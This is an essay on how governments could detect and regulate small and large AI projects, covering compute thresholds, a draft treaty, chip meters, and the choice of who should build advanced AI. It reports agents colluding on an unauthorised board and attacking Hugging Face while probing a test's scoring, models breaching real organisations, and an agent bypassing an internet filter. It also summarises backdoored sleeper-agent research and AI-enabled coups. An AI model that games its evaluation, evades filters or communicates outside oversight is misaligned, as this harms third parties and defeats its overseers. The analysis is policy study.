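A government has to know that an AI project exists before it can stop, license or help it. Large projects are hard to miss because they buy thousands of scarce chips, fill huge buildings, use as much electricity as a town and employ hundreds of specialists. These signs fade as projects get smaller, and most are gone long before a project is small enough for a hobbyist to run.

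Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would require governments to find nearly all of the world's AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they rate eleven ways of finding a cluster at six sizes, from 100,000 H100s down to one, to estimate the size at which each method becomes less effective. The ratings are their own judgment, since nobody has tried this. They also assume that governments have new legal powers and a strong wish to use them, and governments today can detect much less.

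### What gives a large project away

Chips are the first thing authorities can track, because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC, production depends on ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns, and on the two or three companies that dominate the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, and sales records show who bought them. Scher and colleagues think a government could rely on sales records to find domestic clusters of 1,000 H100s, but not clusters of 100 or 16. They also estimate that much larger numbers of chips have already gone missing, with smugglers taking between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

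Satellites can spot a data centre with over 10,000 H100s by its large footprint, its own electrical substation and its distinctive heat signature. They are only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips and no use for finding 100, which fit into a few cabinets in an ordinary office building. An inspector who walked in would recognise the equipment immediately, but would first need a reason to visit.

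As projects get smaller, electricity use stops being a useful way to detect them even sooner. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, the same as a fast home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data useful only for clusters of 10,000 or more.

Even then, a meter doesn't show what the computers are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can look much like AI training, and that no published study measures how often power data would raise a false alarm. A supermarket can use as much power as training the 2022 language model BLOOM did, about 150 kilowatts on average.

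Cloud companies, by contrast, bill for every chip-hour, so they have a record of even the smallest project. The earlier example of eight H100s for 30 days comes to 5,760 chip-hours. At the same efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Only the larger run stands out in the company's records.

According to Ansari, software can already distinguish AI training from other computing work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to fool it. An authority would also need to know which training is harmful, since thousands of customers train models and almost all of them are harmless. Each computing provider sees only its own customers, so no one sees all of them.

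The US government briefly asked for some of this information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That threshold is 100,000 times Hibbard's 2003 limit, and reaching it takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Finally, authorities could watch the people who build AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. An intelligence agency could keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and 4.8 million have taken Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course. Free education has made the number of people with basic skills far too large to watch. Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to machine intelligence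 might involve only a few researchers with commonly available hardware.

Whistleblowers can help at almost any size, as long as the project has more than one member. For a single H100, none of the eleven methods is rated even "somewhat useful", and the time a government would need to register such machines is listed as "Never".

### Whom present laws cover

Current laws don't try to reach that far down. The table gives the main tests in the European Union, California and New York.

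| Law | Training compute | Yearly revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | about 10^23 FLOP | no test | technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | no test | assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53, frontier developers | over 10^26 | no test | short public report on each model, report critical safety incidents |
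| California SB 53, large frontier developers | over 10^26 | over $500 million | also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | over 10^26 | over $500 million | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. A small project with 36 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, enough to reach the lowest threshold in the table. That would matter if it released the model in Europe, although the Act treats some open models more leniently. At the same rate, the project would need 22 years to reach 10^25 and 220 years to reach 10^26.

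Fine-tuning rarely brings a small project under these laws either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. The fine-tuning that produced s1 used about 1/350,000 as much as the original training.

California's rule is less clear. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts both a model's original training and any later fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The natural reading is that a hobbyist who fine-tunes a company's enormous model isn't a frontier developer, though a court might have to settle it.

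Legislators left small developers out on purpose. They wrote in the bill's opening findings that the law should track the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This makes sense because the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In 2025 the models most likely to contribute to such an incident came from a few rich companies, and a two-person start-up can't easily pay for lawyers and risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

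The bill's supporters also made changes to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Attorney General lost the power to change who was covered. Instead, a state department will recommend changes every year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

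Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same gap. The legislature knew about the gap, and wrote in another of the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting to legislate is reasonable if the danger grows slowly enough for a legislature to notice, but it wouldn't help against a sudden discovery.

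### A draft treaty with much lower limits

MIRI's draft treaty shows what reaching further down would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades. It would have these limits:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
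- Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any training above 10^22 FLOP would need approval in advance.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or with more memory, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The approval rule would affect even modest projects. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $21,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Its developers would have to hand over their code, give officials access to the training data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The month-long project on eight H100s would narrowly avoid these requirements because it uses 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

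Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen because very few individuals own that many, and because clusters of fewer than 100 are already hard to find. Governments would register clusters of over 10,000 on the first day, those over 1,000 by day 10 and those over 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years.

The limits on chips and on training are meant to support each other. A group running 16 H100s at 8-bit precision and half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned. These limits work reasonably well against people who use present methods, because recent frontier models needed far more than 10^24 FLOP.

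The treaty works much less well against somebody who finds a design like the brain's. The middle estimate for the computation in a human lifetime was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the same 16 chips could do in about seven months. The run would be illegal without approval, but the treaty does not monitor that hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would not hold up if a method that needs far less computing succeeded.

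The proposed treaty would therefore restrict research as well. It would cover work that greatly improves general-purpose AI or makes it much cheaper to train, work on training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. This part of the treaty matters most for small projects, but it is also the hardest to check because satellite photographs can't reveal ideas.

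### What the treaty would cost

Science would lose a lot, because countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or even teaching banned research. Officials might well ban the GPT-2 speed contest, and networks that train models over the internet would be an obvious target. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue, but it often uses methods from general-purpose AI.

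Researchers would also lose some privacy. Governments could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors examining training data could see medical or banking records, although the draft requires logs and safeguards against copying.

Most owners of ordinary computers would notice no change. But a university department with three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit and might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely. Many researchers already use rented computers remotely, so the inconvenience is tolerable. The loss of independence is more serious, because somebody else could switch the machines off.

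Scher and colleagues acknowledge most of these drawbacks and add others, including the end of the American lead in AI and a risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They argue that a race to superintelligence is worse, partly because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Whether readers are convinced depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, as Scher and colleagues do for the sake of argument, could accept a great deal of inconvenience to prevent it, while someone who puts it at one in 10,000 would find the treaty far out of proportion to the risk.

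### Checking the chips themselves

Better hardware could make inspections less intrusive. One simple method is to allow only slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the owner can still run existing models but can't practically train a large one. Inspectors can also ask the owner to declare what each chip did, then rerun a sample of the work to check.

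A more ambitious idea is to refine Hibbard's 2003 chip controls by putting a meter inside each chip. In one design that Ansari describes, small security blocks hold an allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up less than half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

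The meter wouldn't take up much space, but nobody has built a working one that can resist tampering by a determined owner. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari reviews 20 such mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chip meters, then another four years before enough chips have them. Older chips would keep working without them.

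The meters would also have to be in the right chips. If only data-centre chips had them, an authority couldn't monitor the use of gaming cards. Putting them in every gaming card as well would bring government licensing into millions of homes.

### How better methods wear the limits down

*The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. These include smuggled chips, hostile relations between the United States and China, and public dependence on AI. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of those are continued progress in training methods and entirely new approaches that need less computing, both hard to undo because knowledge of a better algorithm can't be erased.

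An RTX 5090 gaming card has about a fifth of the speed of an H100, so the treaty's limit of 16 H100s equals about 75 such cards. Suppose that limit is the most computing power governments can safely ignore today. If methods become three times more efficient every year, the safe limit will fall to a single gaming card in just under four years. At six times a year, this will take about two and a half years, and at 60 times, one year. These are the same three estimates of efficiency gains as before, and gains at small scale may be slower.

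Even the slowest of these would take less time than the chip meters, which need at least five and a half years. This is why the treaty's drafters think limits on hardware can't last without limits on research.

The other three nearly irreversible changes are training a dangerous model, releasing it, and letting loose one that can copy itself. *The Closing Window* notes that the largest open models take up about a terabyte. That fits on a cheap hard drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model couldn't prove to a rival that no copy remained. If that model could do AI research, a small project with a copy might improve it without a large training run.

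The paper has five recommendations for governments:

1. Find out where existing AI chips are, and build location tracking into new ones.
2. Keep chip manufacturing in a few places.
3. Develop ways of monitoring what chips do.
4. Require AI companies to report what their models can do, with protection for whistleblowers.
5. Start talks between the United States and China, including exchanges of information.

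None of these would stop AI development now, and most would be useful for much milder policies. The first includes a measure aimed at small projects, which would restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent from cloud companies instead. That would leave a record of far more small projects. It would also give a few cloud companies a lot of power over who can do research, and it wouldn't cover gaming cards.

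Barnett argues for acting early because nobody will know when the last chance has passed. That is a good argument for undemanding measures, such as reporting. It is a weaker argument for burdensome ones, because the same uncertainty means governments could maintain them for years with no way to tell whether they were necessary.

### Lower limits, or rules about use

Governments can lower the limits as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, and the United States and China would then have to approve the change. The European Commission can also adjust the EU's threshold.

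Lowering a limit is a sensible response for a few years. But each reduction covers more people who are doing nothing dangerous, so it meets more resistance. So far, the pressure in Europe has been to raise the limit. Ansari cites advice to move the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because so many ordinary models now exceed the lower figure. Any limit, like Hibbard's, also has to stay above the power of ordinary computers.

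Others would rather regulate what people do with AI. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to base policy on. Rules about use avoid that problem because they apply however the model was trained. A bank can check suspicious payments, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to make part of a dangerous virus. These checks work equally well whether a criminal uses a large model, a small one or no AI at all.

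Checks on use are better than limits on computing for dealing with fraud, and they work whenever a harmful plan has to pass through somebody who can stop it. They are much less suited to accidents with human-level AI, because the builder may not intend to use the system for anything illegal, and the first sign of trouble may be something the system does by itself. Governments will probably need both, with limits on computing for the largest projects and checks on use for everyone else.

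### Which small projects could anyone notice?

The table applies all this to some of the earlier examples. "Nobody in particular" means no company or authority would have a reason to look.

| Project | FLOP | Who could notice today | Duties under present law | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning like s1's, on rented chips | 10^19 | the cloud company | almost none | allowed |
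| A GPT-2-level model on a gaming card | 4 × 10^19 | nobody in particular | none | allowed |
| Eight rented H100s for 30 days | 8 × 10^21 | the cloud company | none | allowed |
| 36 H100s of its own for a year | 4.5 × 10^23 | the seller, perhaps the landlord | some in the EU, if released there | monitored site and approval needed |
| A new brain-like design on one gaming card | unknown | nobody in particular | none | research restricted, hardware unwatched |

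A small project that rents chips is visible to the company it rents from, and one that buys dozens of data-centre chips leaves a sales record, but nobody has to tell a government in either case. A person working at home on a gaming card leaves no sign that distinguishes the work from playing games. Most small projects become known because their builders publish the results, usually with the code. An authority would therefore learn more about small projects by reading what people post online than from satellite images, though it would miss projects whose builders chose not to publish.

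This gap is tolerable for now because projects small enough to go unnoticed are far from building human-level AI with known methods. The exception is a project that starts from a very capable published model, in which case authorities would need to act before that model is published.

If a single gaming card were ever enough to build human-level AI, governments could no longer control it by restricting computing power. People buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and a ban on new sales would leave all the old ones in use. Finding the few used for dangerous projects would require monitoring inside people's homes, close to the surveillance system that Bostrom described. Even Scher and colleagues, who would accept a halt lasting decades, doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and say it would not be morally desirable.

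Governments would then have to rely on checks on how AI is used, strong defences, and the people who understood the method keeping it secret. Governments might have a few years' warning if the method came through steady improvement, but perhaps none if it came from a single new idea.

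## Who should be trusted to build it

Large projects are visible enough for governments to have some say in who builds human-level AI. People have proposed trusting a small group of safety specialists, open developers worldwide, the leading companies, governments, or nobody. Four tests help compare these options. A builder should be competent enough to make the system and to tell whether it is safe. Its incentives should reward care, or at least not punish it. It should be accountable, so that somebody outside can stop it or replace the people in charge. Outsiders should also be able to check its work without relying on its word.

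A builder can easily pass one test and fail another. For example, an on-site auditor may see everything but have no power to change it, while a court can stop a company, but only after someone reports what the company did. Good intentions aren't among the tests because every candidate claims to have them.

### Safety specialists

The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, wanted the first human-level AI to be built by people who understood the danger. At a long meeting that year, three outsiders questioned its plans: Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, a biologist who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, answered them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript.

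Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He thought another group could build the AI instead, but it had to be far more worried than any existing AI project and design for safety from the beginning. He doubted that anyone could add safety to a finished system.

Karnofsky wanted safe AI to become an open academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky's best argument in reply was that he couldn't picture everyone learning to build a safe AI without somebody having learned to build an unsafe one five years earlier. He thought getting the goals right was only a tenth of the work, and the rest was building a capable AI to an unusually rigorous standard. Muehlhauser worried that other people would use what was learned from that work to build an unsafe AI.

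The visitors asked why MIRI would be better at this than anyone else. Yudkowsky said he didn't really know, but suggested that he chose problems by their importance and attacked his own ideas as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky agreed that choosing problems by importance was rare. He thought attacking one's own ideas was standard in science and would become so in this field too, once researchers took the field seriously.

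Amodei objected that the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's evidence for his special skill came from a field that hardly existed and whose importance was in dispute. Amodei asked for an example from any other field, and Yudkowsky didn't give one. Steinhardt added that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with him about things he considered settled. Yudkowsky admitted that it could look that way from outside.

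The transcript also has some direct evidence about competence. Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A group that expects to build human-level AI before everyone else needs to know which methods work best, though one bad guess about methods doesn't refute Yudkowsky's reasoning about safety.

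Karnofsky concluded that the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and his team. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005) had already argued that such a small group was unlikely to beat Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Hibbard expected that if it did, the government would take over the project and threaten its members with prison. He cited as a precedent the computer scientist George Davida, who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and received a secrecy order. But the government lifted that order within months after protests, so the precedent is weaker than Hibbard suggested.

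A nonprofit has a good answer on incentives, since it has no shareholders to hurry it. The institute's answer on accountability was much stranger. It hoped that its AI would work out what humanity would collectively want and act on that, so that the programmers wouldn't impose their own wishes. Hibbard pointed out that people's wishes might not converge on one answer. The system would then decline to create superintelligent minds, but other builders could still create them. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check the group's work, because the group would have to keep much of it secret.

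Investors have since backed the idea. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within months. That may protect it from some commercial pressure, but outsiders know very little about what it is doing.

### Many open developers

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel reconstructed the institute's argument that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably end humanity. He said the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he didn't. Two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Joel Pitt argued that nobody could guarantee safety, so developers should improve the odds by teaching early systems ethics, involving many people, and developing the theory alongside the software.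 Their ninth recommendation was to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

OpenAI began with a similar belief in openness. Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote in its founding statement of December 2015 that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as possible. They promised that OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents. Sam Altman, another founder, told the journalist Steven Levy that month that many AIs would be able to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and together restrain the rest.

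OpenAI's founders soon qualified this. In a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for computing power, and in 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4. A builder's incentives can therefore change when it needs more money, even if its founders meant what they said.

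Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known recent case for open weights in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions running open models at scale could hold off small groups that misuse them. He also said Meta could be open because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta kept its flagship Muse Spark closed in 2026 but released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights that August.

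Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues offered a more careful defence in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that critics should measure only the risk open models add to what criminals can already do with search engines or closed models, and found that most studies of misuse hadn't done this. It's a good standard, but the added risk changes as models improve. In 2024 an open model added little to a skilled hacker's abilities, but two years later GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks.

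Open developers do well on half of the fourth test. Anyone can examine a published model, and independent researchers have found many faults that way. But nobody can check what thousands of people do with their copies, and no authority can hold them all to account. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* objects that users can remove a published model's safety measures fairly easily, and calls openly releasing a smarter-than-human system "astonishingly reckless". That seems right, because the release would be permanent. The objection isn't a good reason to stop people from publishing the models that hobbyists train today.

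### Leading companies with inspectors inside

In September 2026, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

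He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and examines training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
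3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. That would leave the most dangerous systems running inside the companies, where the Hugging Face attack began.

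The companies' best claim to trust is competence. They have built the strongest systems and can study them directly. Amodei wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researching the dangers with the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Karnofsky had said much the same at the meeting with Yudkowsky, arguing that the right laboratory for safety was one where researchers could probe an actual AI. This is a real advantage over MIRI, which had only theory to work with in 2013.

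Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Working inside a company helps evaluators see problems, but the main weakness of the idea is that they may not be able to get those problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. They had seen many of the bank's problems and had legal powers, but they didn't make it act in time. AI evaluators whom a company has invited in don't have those powers, so they are even less able to insist on changes.

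On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still help because breaking a public promise embarrasses a company, but embarrassment is a weak form of accountability.

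The companies' incentives are a serious problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned that week. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* quotes him saying neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

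In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to slow frontier AI development generally. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also described how a careful company can improve its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

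He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks speeding up the field in exchange for better practices is a bad trade.

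Amodei wrote that Anthropic's track record supports its strategy. His own objection from 2013 applies here, because a group can't show that it is unusually careful by grading itself. The evaluators are a much better answer than the track record, provided they can publish what they find and Anthropic can't remove them.

### The companies' record in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

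The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced it on the 16th. OpenAI took another four days, until the 20th, to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic also had failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests went back to April, and one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

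These cases are strong evidence that a large, rich and well-staffed developer can lose track of what its systems are doing. Size may have made the OpenAI attack worse, since a hobbyist can't run 1,200 copies of a frontier model. But the companies' size also helped people find out what had happened. OpenAI had records of the agents' messages, staff to search them, and a reputation it would have risked by hiding the attack. It could also afford to stop some of its work, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it paused part of its training for two weeks.

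The pause didn't solve the problem. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused a wider range of work.

These incidents show that a well-known name and a large safety team can't substitute for outside checks. They don't show that large builders are more dangerous than small ones, because nobody knows how many accidents small projects have had. A hobbyist whose agent broke into a stranger's server might never notice, and would have little reason to tell anyone.

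Anthropic's promises give a different reason for caution. In 2023 it pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the models it was building, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the race to careless ones. But the old pledge was supposed to apply when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing would hurt it because it has competitors.

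Seven months later the same company promised outside evaluators access, which Nolan (2026) calls permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic may well keep this promise, but the public has no way to make it do so. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would judge when that condition applies. The public could rely more on both promises if the law required Anthropic to keep them.

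### Governments, alone or together

An elected government can pass such laws, and voters can remove it. Hibbard preferred elected representatives to the Singularity Institute for this reason. A government can also stop a careless competitor, which no company can do. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would ever understand AI well enough to act, while Karnofsky expected powerful people to take an interest once somebody explained the implications for national security. Karnofsky was more accurate about whether governments would pay attention, but it's less clear that they have understood AI.

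American policy in 2026 illustrates the difficulty. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI, 17 months after revoking Biden's. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of government access to new models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing after the industry objected, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

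The government then kept its procedure for reviewing models confidential. In September, campaigners asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy about a model's dangerous abilities is sensible, but voters can't hold a government to account for a review whose rules they haven't seen. A government that builds AI itself would probably keep much more secret, because its armed forces and intelligence agencies would want the system too.

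Another difficulty is how slowly governments act. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei), an essay from June, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs a company that those governments might regulate, so readers should allow for his interest, though he was asking governments to move faster.

A project owned by many countries would give each of them less reason to fear the result. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on development by anyone else and share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis didn't try to explain how countries would come to agree on the ban.

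Supporters of such projects often call them a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. CERN shows that countries can run a very difficult technical project together for decades. But its founding treaty requires it to publish its results and forbids military work, so its members have little to hide from each other. A joint AI project would have to keep its most important results secret, even from its own members' spies. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union refused.

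A joint project would do well on accountability if its members could overrule each other in practice, and every member would have a reason to check the work. Its competence would depend on attracting researchers who can earn very high salaries elsewhere. It might also be slow, though that would be an advantage if everyone else had stopped.

### The danger of too few builders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that if only a few people control human-level AI, they might use it to take power. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police, and those people can refuse. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader might not need their cooperation.

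Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone inside an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models could pass on when they help build their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

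A secret loyalty could be very hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the year in the user's message was 2023 and to add security holes when it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An outside auditor, unlike the experimenters, wouldn't know which trigger to look for.

This danger has to be weighed against the earlier argument for keeping the number of builders low, and the earlier figures allow a rough comparison. If each builder has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, going from a thousand builders to five reduces the yearly risk from 63% to 0.5%. Going from five to one reduces it only to 0.1%. That second step does more harm than good if a monopoly adds more than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance that somebody seizes power.

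With those numbers, the risk of a coup is a good reason to prefer five builders to one, but a poor reason to prefer a thousand to five. This conclusion depends on the assumption that each builder has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year. If that chance were one in a million, a thousand builders would cause a disaster only about once in a thousand years, and the fear of a monopoly could easily matter more.

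Control can also be shared widely even if there are few builders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers publish rules about what their systems will refuse to do, let outsiders audit for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. A legislature or court with its own access could notice if a president or company was misusing the same system. Builders could do all this without publishing the model's parameters, but they would have to accept limits on their own power, which a builder planning a coup would resist.

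### Nobody for now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

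Keep The Future Human gives a reason why no existing institution should build even human-level AI. If a company or country came close to succeeding but couldn't control the system, every other country would be in danger. If it could control the system, its rivals would still be in danger because it could use the system against them. Either way, a nuclear-armed rival would have a motive to steal or destroy the system. Even a trustworthy builder would face this problem unless it could convince its rivals that it was trustworthy.

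This is a strong argument against a race between hostile countries. It is less convincing if AI improves gradually and several countries stay at similar levels, as has mostly happened so far, because no single moment would then justify risking a war. According to the essay, development could still go well if many parties agreed on it and kept the system under control, but present conditions probably don't allow this.

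Amodei considers halting AI development neither possible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian countries might build human-level AI first, and that AI could cure diseases much sooner. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so even a short delay to important cures would cause many deaths. Whether avoiding those deaths justifies the danger depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is the main disagreement between supporters and opponents of a ban.

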